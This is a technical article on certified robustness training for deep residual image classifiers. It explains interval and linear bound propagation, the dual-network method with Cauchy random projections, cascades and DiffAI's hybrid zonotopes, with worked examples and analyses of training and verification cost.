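# Certified robustness training for deep residual networks: training time and the limits of verifiers

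## What certified training computes and where its cost comes from

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Such a network computes a score (a logit) for every class and answers with the highest-scoring class. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, called adversarial perturbations, can make an ordinary network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers seek a proof that covers every change up to a stated size because tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack.

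Proving that a network is robust takes extra computation, some of it during training. This is a particular problem for deep residual networks (ResNets), a common design for image classification in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. A ResNet can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and both the training method and the later verification program have to bound the value of each one. How much this slows training, and which verifiers can still run on the trained network, depends on what certified training computes at each step.

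### The property and the training objective

A network is robust at an input x with correct label y if y gets the highest score for every allowed perturbation of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice in this field, each coordinate of x may change independently by up to a radius ε, so the allowed inputs fill a box around x. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

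A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in the box is above zero. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) define robustness this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated radius. Some papers report its complement, the verified error.

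Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ; x, y) small on unperturbed inputs, where the loss measures how far the scores are from favouring the correct class. It does so batch by batch. Each batch goes forward through the network to give the loss and then backward to give the gradient, and T will stand for the cost of those two passes together. Robust training has a harder objective:

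min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as the verification problem, so every practical method approximates it. Adversarial training approximates it from below, and certified training from above.

Adversarial training searches for an input with high loss and trains on it. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box, then repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the box. The loss where the search ends may be lower than the true maximum in the box, but never higher. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* that PGD can therefore miss a misclassified input. They ran 200 PGD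 steps from ten random starts on a picture of a handwritten eight, with a radius of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst input they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box found an input that the network classified as a two.

The gap is much wider on larger networks. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with PGD at a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 88.67% of the clean test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved none of the first ten images robust. Many of those images may well be robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. This is the practical reason to bring the proof into training.

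Certified training replaces the inner maximum with a quantity L̄ that a program can compute and that is never smaller than the maximum. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, write the requirement as

L̄(θ; x, y, ε) ≥ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y)

To build L̄, the program computes a lower limit for the correct class's score and an upper limit for every other score, each valid throughout the box. It feeds these worst-case scores into the ordinary loss function. Gradient descent on L̄ pushes the lower limit up and the upper limits down, and the input is certified once the lower limit exceeds every upper limit. Gowal and colleagues mix this loss with the loss on the clean input and increase the radius from zero to its target during an opening phase called the warmup.

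More recent methods, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, train with losses that are not true upper limits on the worst loss. SABR applies the bounds only to a small box around an input found by a PGD search, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the certified loss. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe such methods as the more effective group. In their benchmark, MTL-IBP reached 64.41% certified accuracy and 78.82% clean accuracy in the setting where the PGD network had no certified images. The certification is still rigorous because a separate verifier produces the proof for each test input after training. The training loss only has to produce a network on which that verifier succeeds.

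### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to compute the limits is interval bound propagation (IBP), which some papers call the Box domain. The program keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron and carries them through the network one layer at a time. For an affine layer, meaning a convolution or a fully connected layer of the form Wz + b, the arithmetic is simplest with the centre μ and the radius r of each interval:

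μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radii add up regardless of the signs of the weights, because each input can move in whichever direction is worse. Most affine layers are followed by the ReLU function, max(0, h). It never decreases as h grows, so its bounds are l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u). Gowal and colleagues set out these formulas, which appear unchanged in recent work such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

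A network with two hidden neurons can illustrate both the method and its weakness. Let the input be (2, 1) and ε = 1, so x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2]. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and a ReLU turns them into z₁ and z₂. The output is the margin m = z₁ − z₂ + 1 of the correct class over the only other class. On the unperturbed input, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the margin is 3.

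IBP starts with an input interval of centre (2, 1) and radius (1, 1). The hidden neurons have centres 3 and 1, and both have radius 2, so h₁ lies in [1, 5] and h₂ in [−1, 3]. After the ReLU the intervals are [1, 5] and [0, 3], with centres 3 and 1.5 and radii 2 and 1.5. The margin has centre 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and radius 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so it lies in [−1, 6]. The lower end is negative, so IBP cannot certify this input.

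Yet the network is robust there, since the true range of the margin is [1, 5]. The interval's lower end combines the smallest z₁, which requires x₁ = 1, with the largest z₂, which requires x₁ = 3, and no single input can do both. Intervals lose precision this way wherever two neurons depend on the same input and their values are later combined. They can be exact when each input has only one path to the output. For example, Mao and colleagues use the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], for which interval arithmetic gives the true range, [0, 2].

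An ordinary forward pass multiplies by W once in each affine layer, while IBP multiplies twice, W by the centre and |W| by the radius. Calculating directly with the lower and upper ends would need four multiplications. The ReLU step adds little time. Computing the bounds thus takes about as long as two forward passes, and the backward pass grows in proportion. If an ordinary training batch takes time T, an IBP batch takes roughly 2T, or 3T if the loss on the clean input is also computed.

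Old measurements roughly agree with this estimate. On one Titan Xp graphics card, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set) for standard training of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5, since every step needs its own forward and backward pass. Shi and colleagues measured larger networks on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti card. IBP took 1.8 times as long as standard training on a seven-layer convolutional network (54.8 seconds per epoch against 30.0) and 2.6 times as long on a wide residual network (114.7 against 43.7). Per batch, then, interval-based certified training takes a modest multiple of the time needed for standard training and can be faster than adversarial training. If certified training takes much longer overall, most of the extra time must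 have another source.

IBP's bounds are crude, and on an arbitrary network they are often too loose to be useful. On a freshly initialized deep network they can be so wide that training fails without a long warmup. Training on the bounds changes the network so that the bounds become tighter. Gowal and colleagues took networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 and compared the verified error from IBP alone with the error from an exact solver. At a radius of 8/255 the two were almost the same, at 68.44% and 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with 55.88% from IBP and 49.98% from the exact solver.

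### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids much of the loss of precision in the two-neuron example. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons, so terms in the same input can cancel before the program computes any numerical range. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this kind. Affine layers cause no difficulty, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so the method only has to approximate at the ReLU.

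A ReLU neuron whose interval lies entirely at or above zero is active, and its output equals its input. One whose interval lies entirely at or below zero is inactive and always outputs zero. Both cases are linear and introduce no error. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: some allowed inputs switch it on and others switch it off, and no single linear function matches it across the interval. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, bound such a neuron from above with the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

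z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

In the example h₁ is active, so z₁ = h₁. The neuron h₂ is unstable with l = −1 and u = 3, so z₂ ≤ 0.75(h₂ + 1). The margin subtracts z₂, and the upper line for z₂ therefore gives a lower bound for the margin:

m ≥ h₁ − 0.75(h₂ + 1) + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5. This is above zero, so linear bounds certify an input that interval bounds fail to certify. The true minimum is 1, and the gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the one unstable neuron.

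The program needed the limits −1 and 3 to draw the line for h₂, and here a single interval step supplied them. In a deep network, a full linear method computes these limits for the neurons of every layer by tracing linear functions back to the input. Wong and colleagues found that the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons in the worst case. Variants that need less computation take the intermediate limits from IBP and use linear functions only for the final output.

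Linear bounds are typically tighter than intervals, as *Position* (2025) notes, but Mao and colleagues report that tighter approximations often lead to worse training results, and that the interval box, the least precise approximation, remains the most effective for training. Earlier studies attribute the worse results to a less smooth and sometimes discontinuous loss. Shi and colleagues mention exceptions in older results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where purely linear bounds beat intervals. This pattern helps with large residual networks, because the bound that generally trains best also takes the least computation. In verification after training, however, tighter bounds directly improve results.

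### Incomplete and complete verifiers

IBP returned "unknown" for the toy network at an input where the network is robust. A verifier that can do this is incomplete. Its proofs are still valid, but it can prove robustness at fewer inputs. A complete verifier would settle every input given unlimited time. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately.

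In the example, one split on the sign of h₂ is enough. If h₂ ≥ 0, then z₂ = h₂ and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ + 1, whose minimum over the box is 1. If h₂ ≤ 0, then z₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is at least 2. The margin is therefore at least 1 everywhere in the box, and this bound is exact because the input (1, 0) attains it.

Splitting on each of k unstable neurons can produce up to 2 to the power k cases, so Mao and colleagues treat the number of unstable neurons as a direct measure of how hard a network is to certify. In their seven-layer network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, between 0.97% (from sampling) and 1.26% (from interval bounds) of neurons were unstable. For MTL-IBP the range was 1.53% to 3.42%. Standard training left the most unstable neurons in every setting they examined. Certified training therefore leaves the verifier fewer neurons to split on, but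 1% of 100,000 neurons is still 1,000, far too many for a full enumeration. A usable verifier needs bounds good enough to rule out nearly all the cases early.

In practice everyone sets a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown". Gowal and colleagues counted such inputs as not robust, so their verified error is, if anything, too high. A published certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Network size also limits which verifiers can be used. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), complete verifiers and the tightest incomplete ones could handle only models of the size usual for CIFAR-10, and only looser methods could handle larger ones. These limits may not apply to later verifiers.

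### What a residual block does to intervals

A residual block computes y = x + g(x), where g is a few ordinary layers and a skip connection carries x around them unchanged. Interval bounds lose precision in this addition because both terms depend on the same x.

Suppose a residual block computes y = x + g(x), where g(x) = −0.5x and x lies in [−1, 1]. The block halves its input, so the true range of y is [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range. After ten such blocks in a row, the interval radius is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, while the true radius is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Each step of the calculation is correct, but the final bound is about 59,000 times as wide as the true range.

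If the block had computed x + 0.5x instead, the true range would have been [−1.5, 1.5] and the interval would have been exact. The interval is too wide when the layers cancel part of what the skip connection carries, and a real network contains a mixture of both cases. The interval grows by the same amount whatever the signs, because the radius of a sum is always the sum of the radii. Shi and colleagues show that at the start of training, every residual addition doubles the average interval width, even if the initial weights keep it constant from one layer to the next. They note that halving the weights after each addition removes this factor of two, which does not depend on the width of the layer. However, this corrects only the start of training, and the cancellation problem can return as soon as the weights change.

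Linear bounds handle the same ten blocks without error. The program adds the coefficients 1 and −0.5 on the same x to get 0.5, and only then inserts the range of x. The method of Wong and colleagues carries coefficients backward from the output through both the layers and the skip connection, then adds the two sets. Real blocks contain ReLU neurons, and each unstable one brings back some error, but much of the cancellation remains. Linear bounds therefore improve on intervals most in deep residual networks, where their computing time is also the biggest obstacle.

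### Four sources of cost

A rough formula collects the running times:

total time ≈ (epochs) × (batches per epoch) × cT + (test inputs) × (verification time per input)

The number c is the ratio of the computation needed for a certified batch to that needed for a standard one. Memory does not appear in the formula, but it limits the batch size and affects how many GPUs the training needs. Computation per batch, memory, the number of epochs and certification after training can each be the largest demand on resources, and which one is largest varies considerably across the published cases.

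For IBP, c is between about 2 and 3. Linear bounds can make it much larger. In the old Titan Xp measurements, standard training took 1.5 seconds per epoch and the method of Wong and colleagues took two minutes, 80 times as long, even though it used random estimates instead of the exact calculation to save time. The network had only two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer.

Certified training also uses more memory than standard training. To compute gradients, training has to keep the value of every neuron until the backward pass reaches it, and IBP keeps two values per neuron where standard training keeps one. Linear bounds also need coefficients that link neurons in one layer to neurons in another. Written out in full for two layers of 65,536 neurons each, a single image needs 4.3 billion coefficients, or about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Efficient programs avoid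 most of this by exploiting the structure of convolutions, but linear bounds still need noticeably more memory than IBP. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of physical models, the CROWN routine of the software library auto_LiRPA needed substantially more memory than its IBP routine. When a batch does not fit in memory, the usual remedy is gradient accumulation, in which the program processes the batch in pieces and sums their gradients before it updates the weights. Shi and colleagues did this wherever a network exceeded the memory of one card.

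Training time scales with the number of epochs. Certified training tends to fail if the radius grows too quickly, so earlier methods used very long schedules. Shi and colleagues cite one that ran for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 of warmup. At the 54.8 seconds per epoch they measured for IBP on their convolutional network, 160 epochs take about 2.4 hours and 2,000 epochs take about 30 hours. The longer schedule therefore increases training time by a factor of about twelve, far more than the factor of two or three from interval bounds.

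Many papers report the time for certification after training separately or not at all. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying one network on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set could in the worst case take almost 2,800 hours. Real totals are lower, since a verifier settles most images quickly when the network is well trained. Kaulen and colleagues ran a leading complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, on the networks they had selected for two training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. When they cut the limit to 100 seconds, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between the methods came out the same. Their networks had seven layers and no residual blocks. They conclude that the field should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, and these figures seem to support that, since most of the extra hours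 changed very little.

All four costs depend much more on the number of neurons than on the number of parameters. Bounds are computed for each neuron, and each unstable ReLU adds its own error. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so a layer with few parameters can have many neurons. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues had 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden neurons, and nearly all of those parameters were in one fully connected layer of 512 neurons. Their wide residual network for ImageNet images scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels had only 8 million parameters but 1.8 million hidden neurons. A complete solver was too slow for this network, so they used interval bounds instead, which certified about 6% of the images at a radius of 1/255.

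Seconds per epoch need more caution than any of these counts, because they depend on the graphics card and the batch size. Small batches can leave much of a card idle, and batches that exceed its memory have to be processed in pieces. The 3.5 seconds on a Titan Xp and the 54.8 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti both describe IBP, but the card, network and data all differ, so the ratio between them is meaningless. The ratio of certified to standard training time, measured on the same card with the same network and batch size, is much safer to compare across studies.

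## Random projections on a residual network of 107,000 units

Linear bounds keep much of the cancellation that interval bounds lose at a skip connection, but on a large network the exact calculation takes too much time and memory to repeat for every training batch. In 2018, Wong and colleagues avoided this by using random vectors during training to estimate the terms that need the most computation, and doing the exact calculation only after the network was finished. They trained a residual network with 107,496 neurons on CIFAR-10, which by their timings takes about 28 hours. They reported that their networks were more than ten times as large as any considered in earlier work on certified robustness.

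### The dual network

Wong and Kolter (2017) had already handled networks without skip connections in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They wrote the search for the smallest margin as a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Affine layers fit into this program unchanged. For an unstable ReLU, they allowed every point in the triangle between the function's graph and the line joining its two ends. The program has a variable for every neuron, so solving it for each image and rival class during training would take far too long.

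Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the first, so getting a bound doesn't require finding the best dual solution. Wong and Kolter fix a convenient dual solution and show how to compute it with a single backward pass through a network that has the original network's weights, which they call the dual network.

The pass carries a vector a of coefficients from the output to the input (the papers use the opposite sign). At the output, a is +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival class and 0 elsewhere. An affine layer Wz + b adds bᵀa to a running constant and turns a into Wᵀa. A ReLU layer multiplies each coefficient by 0 if the neuron is inactive, by 1 if it is active and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Wherever an unstable neuron then has a negative coefficient aⱼ, the program adds lⱼ|aⱼ| to the constant. This is a negative number,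 and it accounts for the gap between the ReLU and the line above it. At the input, the bound on the margin is

m ≥ constant + aᵀx − ε‖a‖₁

The ℓ₁ norm ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It appears because the worst perturbation moves every input value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

On the two-neuron network from the previous section, with margin z₁ − z₂ + 1, the output layer sets the constant to 1 and the coefficients to (1, −1). Since h₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 3, the ReLU step changes the coefficients to (1, −0.75) and lowers the constant by 0.75, to 0.25. The first layer then changes the coefficients to (0.25, 1.75). At x = (2, 1) with ε = 1, the bound is 0.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 0.5, the same as direct substitution gave.

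Wong and colleagues extended the dual network to skip connections. Coefficients pass backwards through both the layers and the skip connection, and are added where the two paths meet. In the block y = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], a coefficient of 1 at y becomes −0.5 on the path through the layers. The unstable ReLU halves this to −0.25 and adds a penalty of 0.25. The coefficient on the skip connection stays at 1, so the sum is 0.75 and y is at least −0.75 − 0.25 = −1. A second pass, starting from a coefficient of −1, gives an upper bound of 0.75. The true range is [−1, 0.5], and interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1].

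To justify this for any architecture, Wong and colleagues give each operation its own "dual layer", derived from the Fenchel conjugate, a standard construction in convex analysis. A program can then assemble the dual network piece by piece, much as automatic differentiation assembles a gradient. Batch normalization, a rescaling step in most residual networks, fits less well because it depends on the whole batch. They treat its scale and shift as fixed numbers. They report that batch normalization may help convergence but loosens the bounds, because it centres neuron inputs near zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

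### Why the exact bound is quadratic

The backward pass cannot start until the lower and upper bounds, l and u, are known for every ReLU. A CIFAR-10 image has only nine incorrect classes, so bounding the final margins takes few passes, but finding l and u requires treating every hidden neuron as an output. Wong and Kolter do this layer by layer, running the linear maps forwards so that one pass covers all the neurons in a layer.

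Computing ‖a‖₁ and the penalties for unstable neurons takes most of the time. The first requires the coefficient of each input value separately, so the program sends one vector per input value through the network, with a 1 in that value's place and zeros elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. The penalties require a separate vector for every unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer. The number of passes and the work in each pass both grow with the size of the network, so the total work is quadratic in that size in the worst case.

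The bound is hard to compute because it sums the absolute values of the coefficients. The maps are linear, so passing a single vector of ones through them would give the plain sum. The bias terms are plain sums and take almost no computation.

Memory use grows in the same way. For a training batch of 50 images, the input coefficients of a single layer with 16,384 neurons take about 10 gigabytes, not counting the unstable neurons.

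Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had 4,804 neurons and took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one Titan X graphics card. They estimated that this was between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They called the exact calculation completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images and suggested random projections as one remedy.

### Estimating a norm with Cauchy vectors

A random projection replaces a long list of numbers with a few random combinations of them. Wong and colleagues use the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean. If R₁ to R_D are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the sum a₁R₁ + … + a_D R_D is also a Cauchy number, with scale |a₁| + … + |a_D|, the norm that the bound requires. Li, Hastie and Church analyse this property in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁*. The absolute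 value of a Cauchy number falls below its scale half the time, so the scale is the median of the absolute value.

The program draws r random vectors, each with one Cauchy-distributed number per input value, and sends them through the linear maps instead of the 3,072 separate vectors. This produces r random sums at each neuron, and the median of their absolute values estimates that neuron's norm. The program never computes the individual coefficients. Wong and colleagues set r to 50 in most of their experiments.

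The coefficients (0.25, 1.75) from the example have norm 2. Suppose three draws give the pairs (0.4, −0.3), (−2.0, 1.6) and (1.2, −6.0). The sums are about −0.43, 2.3 and −10.2, and their median absolute value is 2.3, a fair estimate from so few draws. The average absolute value is 4.3, because one extreme draw dominates it. More draws would not fix this, because the average has no finite value to converge to.

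The penalties for unstable neurons count only negative coefficients, and the size of the negative part of a number v is (|v| − v)/2. The sum of penalties therefore splits into a sum of absolute values and a plain sum. Once each entry is multiplied by its neuron's factor l, r Cauchy vectors can estimate the first sum, and the second takes one extra vector. Each earlier ReLU layer therefore contributes r + 1 vectors, however many of its neurons are unstable. The gradient has to flow back only through the entries that supplied the medians, which also saves memory.

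At r = 50, Li and colleagues' large-r formula gives a standard error of about 22% of the true norm. The median also tends to be too high when r is 20 or less, but this bias is negligible above 50.

### Estimates in training and exact bounds afterwards

A 22% error is tolerable in training because the loss only has to move the weights in a useful direction. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the small network reached a verified error of 4.48% with exact training and 4.99% with 50 random vectors. With ten vectors, the test error was still comparable, and an epoch took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti card and used under 700 megabytes of memory. The noise from the random projections also narrowed the gap between training and test error.

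Such errors can invalidate a proof. If the estimate of ‖a‖₁ is too low, the program subtracts too little and the bound on the margin is too high, so the program may certify an input that has an adversarial perturbation. An underestimate in an early layer can also make an unstable neuron look stable, which makes all the later bounds unreliable.

Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound at test time. The calculation is still quadratic, but a verifier does not have to store values for a gradient and can process the images one at a time. The accompanying code, *Provably robust neural networks* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), includes a routine that uses data parallelism for a single image whose exact bound does not fit in memory. Wong and colleagues do not report how long certification took. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which proposes a certificate that takes much less computation,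 later reported that the Wong–Kolter approach was more than 6,000 times slower at certifying than its own.

An intermediate option is a certificate that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, for which Li and colleagues proved limits on the chance of a large error. The certificate fails if any one estimate is too low, and the small MNIST network needs 6,572 of them. For 99% confidence, Wong and colleagues compute each estimate ten times, using 200 random vectors each time, then take the largest result and multiply it by about 1.28. This requires 2,000 vectors, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so computing the input term exactly takes less computation at that size.

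### Time per epoch and the effect of depth

The method's scaling was tested on a Titan X by timing a single convolutional layer on MNIST-sized images as filters were added to widen it. The exact method ran out of memory at 52,800 neurons. The random projections took a constant 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ seconds per neuron up to 4,202,240 neurons, where the run took 0.96 seconds, so the time is linear in the width of the layer. Because the test used only one layer, it doesn't show how the time grows with depth, which matters more for a residual network.

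The epoch times for whole networks give some evidence about the effect of depth. In the table, the neuron counts and seconds per epoch come from Wong and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their figures.

| CIFAR-10 network | Neurons | Seconds per epoch | Milliseconds per neuron | Estimated sums per neuron | Milliseconds per sum | Hours for 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
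| Small (2 convolutional layers) | 6,244 | 48 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Large (4 convolutional layers) | 62,464 | 466 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Residual (4 blocks) | 107,496 | 1,685 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 28.1 |

The time per neuron is nearly the same in the small and large networks but doubles in the residual network. Depth is probably the cause, because a neuron's bound contains one estimated sum for the input and one for each earlier ReLU layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer therefore needs one sum, while a neuron in the tenth needs ten.

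The filter counts and the image size determine each layer's width, and the widths add up to the published totals. The large network has six hidden layers, but more than half of its neurons are in the first, so it needs about 120,000 sums, or 1.9 per neuron. The residual network has ten hidden layers, the first five with 16,384 neurons each, and needs about 432,000 sums, or 4.0 per neuron. Dividing the epoch time by the number of sums gives 3.9 milliseconds per sum for both networks, so depth accounts for almost all of the increase in time per neuron. The small network takes 5.7 milliseconds per sum, perhaps because fixed overheads take a larger share of the time when a batch lasts only 48 milliseconds.

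The MNIST timings agree fairly well, with 7.1 milliseconds per sum for the large network and 6.5 for the residual one. This comparison assumes that the large network has 48,064 neurons, as its layers imply, because the printed figure of 28,064 looks like a misprint. Oddly, MNIST epochs took longer than CIFAR-10 epochs (2,174 seconds for the residual network), and MNIST's extra training images explain only part of the difference. The paper doesn't name the graphics card used for any of these epoch times, so they are safest to compare within one dataset.

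The claim that the method scales linearly thus holds for a fixed depth. With layers of equal width, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of sums. Suppose the same 107,496 neurons were spread evenly over 34 layers, the depth of one of the residual networks in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019). Each neuron would then need 17.5 sums on average, and at 3.9 milliseconds per sum, an epoch would take about two hours.

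Wong and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with batches of 50 images, increasing the radius to its target over the first 20 epochs. For the residual network this comes to 28 hours, a short schedule by the standards of early certified training. Nearly all of that time is spent processing the batches, which take 1.7 seconds each.

The paper says this training is slower than standard training by a constant factor, but it gives no standard-training time for any of its networks, so the factor is unknown. A count of operations gives a rough estimate. With 50 vectors for each of 4.0 sums, the program computes about 200 numbers per neuron, where an ordinary forward pass computes one. The same count for the small MNIST network is about 70, not far from the 80-fold slowdown that Gowal and colleagues measured on a network of similar depth. A factor of around 200 is therefore plausible for the residual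 network, though nobody seems to have published a measurement. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* puts the memory use of the Wong–Kolter approach at roughly 35 times that of standard training per image.

### What the larger networks gained

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues report the verified error from the exact bound and the standard error, which counts only misclassified clean images:

| Network | Radius | Verified error | Standard error | Verified error, cascade | Standard error, cascade |
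|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| Large | 2/255 | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
| Residual | 2/255 | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| Small | 8/255 | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| Large | 8/255 | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
| Residual | 8/255 | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The best earlier verified error at 2/255 was 80%, so all three networks were a large advance, but the residual network contributed little to it. Its certified accuracy of 53.89% is half a point above the large network's, and it took 3.6 times as long to train. The half point may well be noise, because there is only one published figure per network and no repeated runs. At 8/255 the residual network beats the large one by five points, but only because the large one did badly there. The small network comes within about one point of the residual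 network, with epochs 35 times shorter.

Interval training soon improved on these results at the larger radius, where the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had a verified error of 68.44%. At 2/255, their verified error of 49.98%, computed with an exact solver, was still worse than the residual network's 46.11%.

The paper attributes the weak return on size to the training loss. The term ε‖a‖₁ penalises large weights, much as a regulariser does, and it had driven whole filters to zero in many of the trained networks. A bigger network therefore leaves some of its capacity unused. On MNIST, increasing the depth from two convolutional layers to six did reduce the verified error, from 5.28% to 4.20%. Widening a network helped only up to a point, after which the test error rose again.

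### Cascades

Wong and colleagues train several networks in sequence to recover some of the unused capacity. The first trains on all the images, the second only on those that the first cannot certify, the third on those that remain uncertified, and so on. To classify a new image, the program tries the networks in order and returns the answer of the first that can certify its own prediction. If none can, the image gets no certificate.

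At 2/255, the cascade reduces the residual network's verified error from 46.11% to 36.41%, a far larger gain than any from increasing network size. Standard error rises from 31.72% to 35.93%, so the network loses about four points of clean accuracy and gains almost ten points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, verified error falls by about seven points and standard error also falls slightly.

The paper gives no training times for cascades. If the first residual network leaves 46% of the training images uncertified, as it does with test images, training the second adds about 13 hours to the first network's 28. Small networks train much faster. The authors plot a cascade of five on CIFAR-10, and five full runs of the small network take at most four hours. Their small cascade left 39.35% of test images uncertified at 2/255, nearly seven points fewer than the single residual network.

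However, the guarantee has a gap, because the certificate covers only the network that gave the answer, and a perturbed image may get its answer from a different network. Suppose inputs lie on a line, the radius is 1, and the first network answers "cat" above 0 and "dog" below. A dog at 0.5 is too close to this boundary for the first network to certify, so the second network answers "dog" and certifies it. If an attacker moves the input to 1.4, it is more than 1 away from the first network's boundary, so that network certifies "cat" and the cascade returns "cat". A change of 0.9, less than the radius, has flipped the answer on an input that the cascade had counted as certified.

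This kind of flip can happen only if another network in the cascade, earlier or later, misclassifies the original image, because a certificate for the perturbed image also covers the original. If every network classifies the original correctly, an attacker can at most prevent the perturbed image from being certified. The published results do not include how many certified images are protected from flips in this way, so the single-network errors are safer to compare with other methods.

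## DiffAI's training of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100

Wong and colleagues computed their bounds backwards, from the output to the input, whereas DiffAI, a program from a group at ETH Zurich, works forward. Like IBP, it carries a description of all the allowed inputs through the network, but it can also track how the errors of different neurons depend on each other. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, which is named after abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that follows a whole set of inputs through a program and computes a set containing every possible output.

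In 2019, Mirman, Singh and Vechev applied DiffAI to much deeper networks in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. They trained ResNet-34, which has nine times as many neurons as the residual network of 2018, and DenseNet-100, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. An epoch took about three minutes for ResNet-34 and about twelve for DenseNet-100. Training at this size was feasible, but fewer test images could be certified for these networks than for much smaller plain networks in the same study.

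### Hybrid zonotopes

DiffAI describes the possible values of a neuron with a hybrid zonotope:

value = c + bβ + e₁η₁ + e₂η₂ + … + e_mη_m

Here c is the centre, b is the uncorrelated error, and e₁ to e_m are the correlated errors. The variables β and η₁ to η_m can each take any value between −1 and 1. Each neuron has its own β, so b works like the radius of an interval. All neurons share η₁ to η_m, which lets errors from a common source cancel. The neuron's interval has centre c and radius b + |e₁| + … + |e_m|. With m = 0, the method reduces to IBP.

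An affine layer treats the centres and uncorrelated errors as IBP does, and multiplies each set of correlated errors by W. The correlated errors therefore keep their signs, so they can partly cancel at a skip connection. In the block y = x − 0.5x from the first section, intervals gave a radius of 1.5. If the error of x is correlated, its coefficients 1 and −0.5 add up to the exact radius, 0.5.

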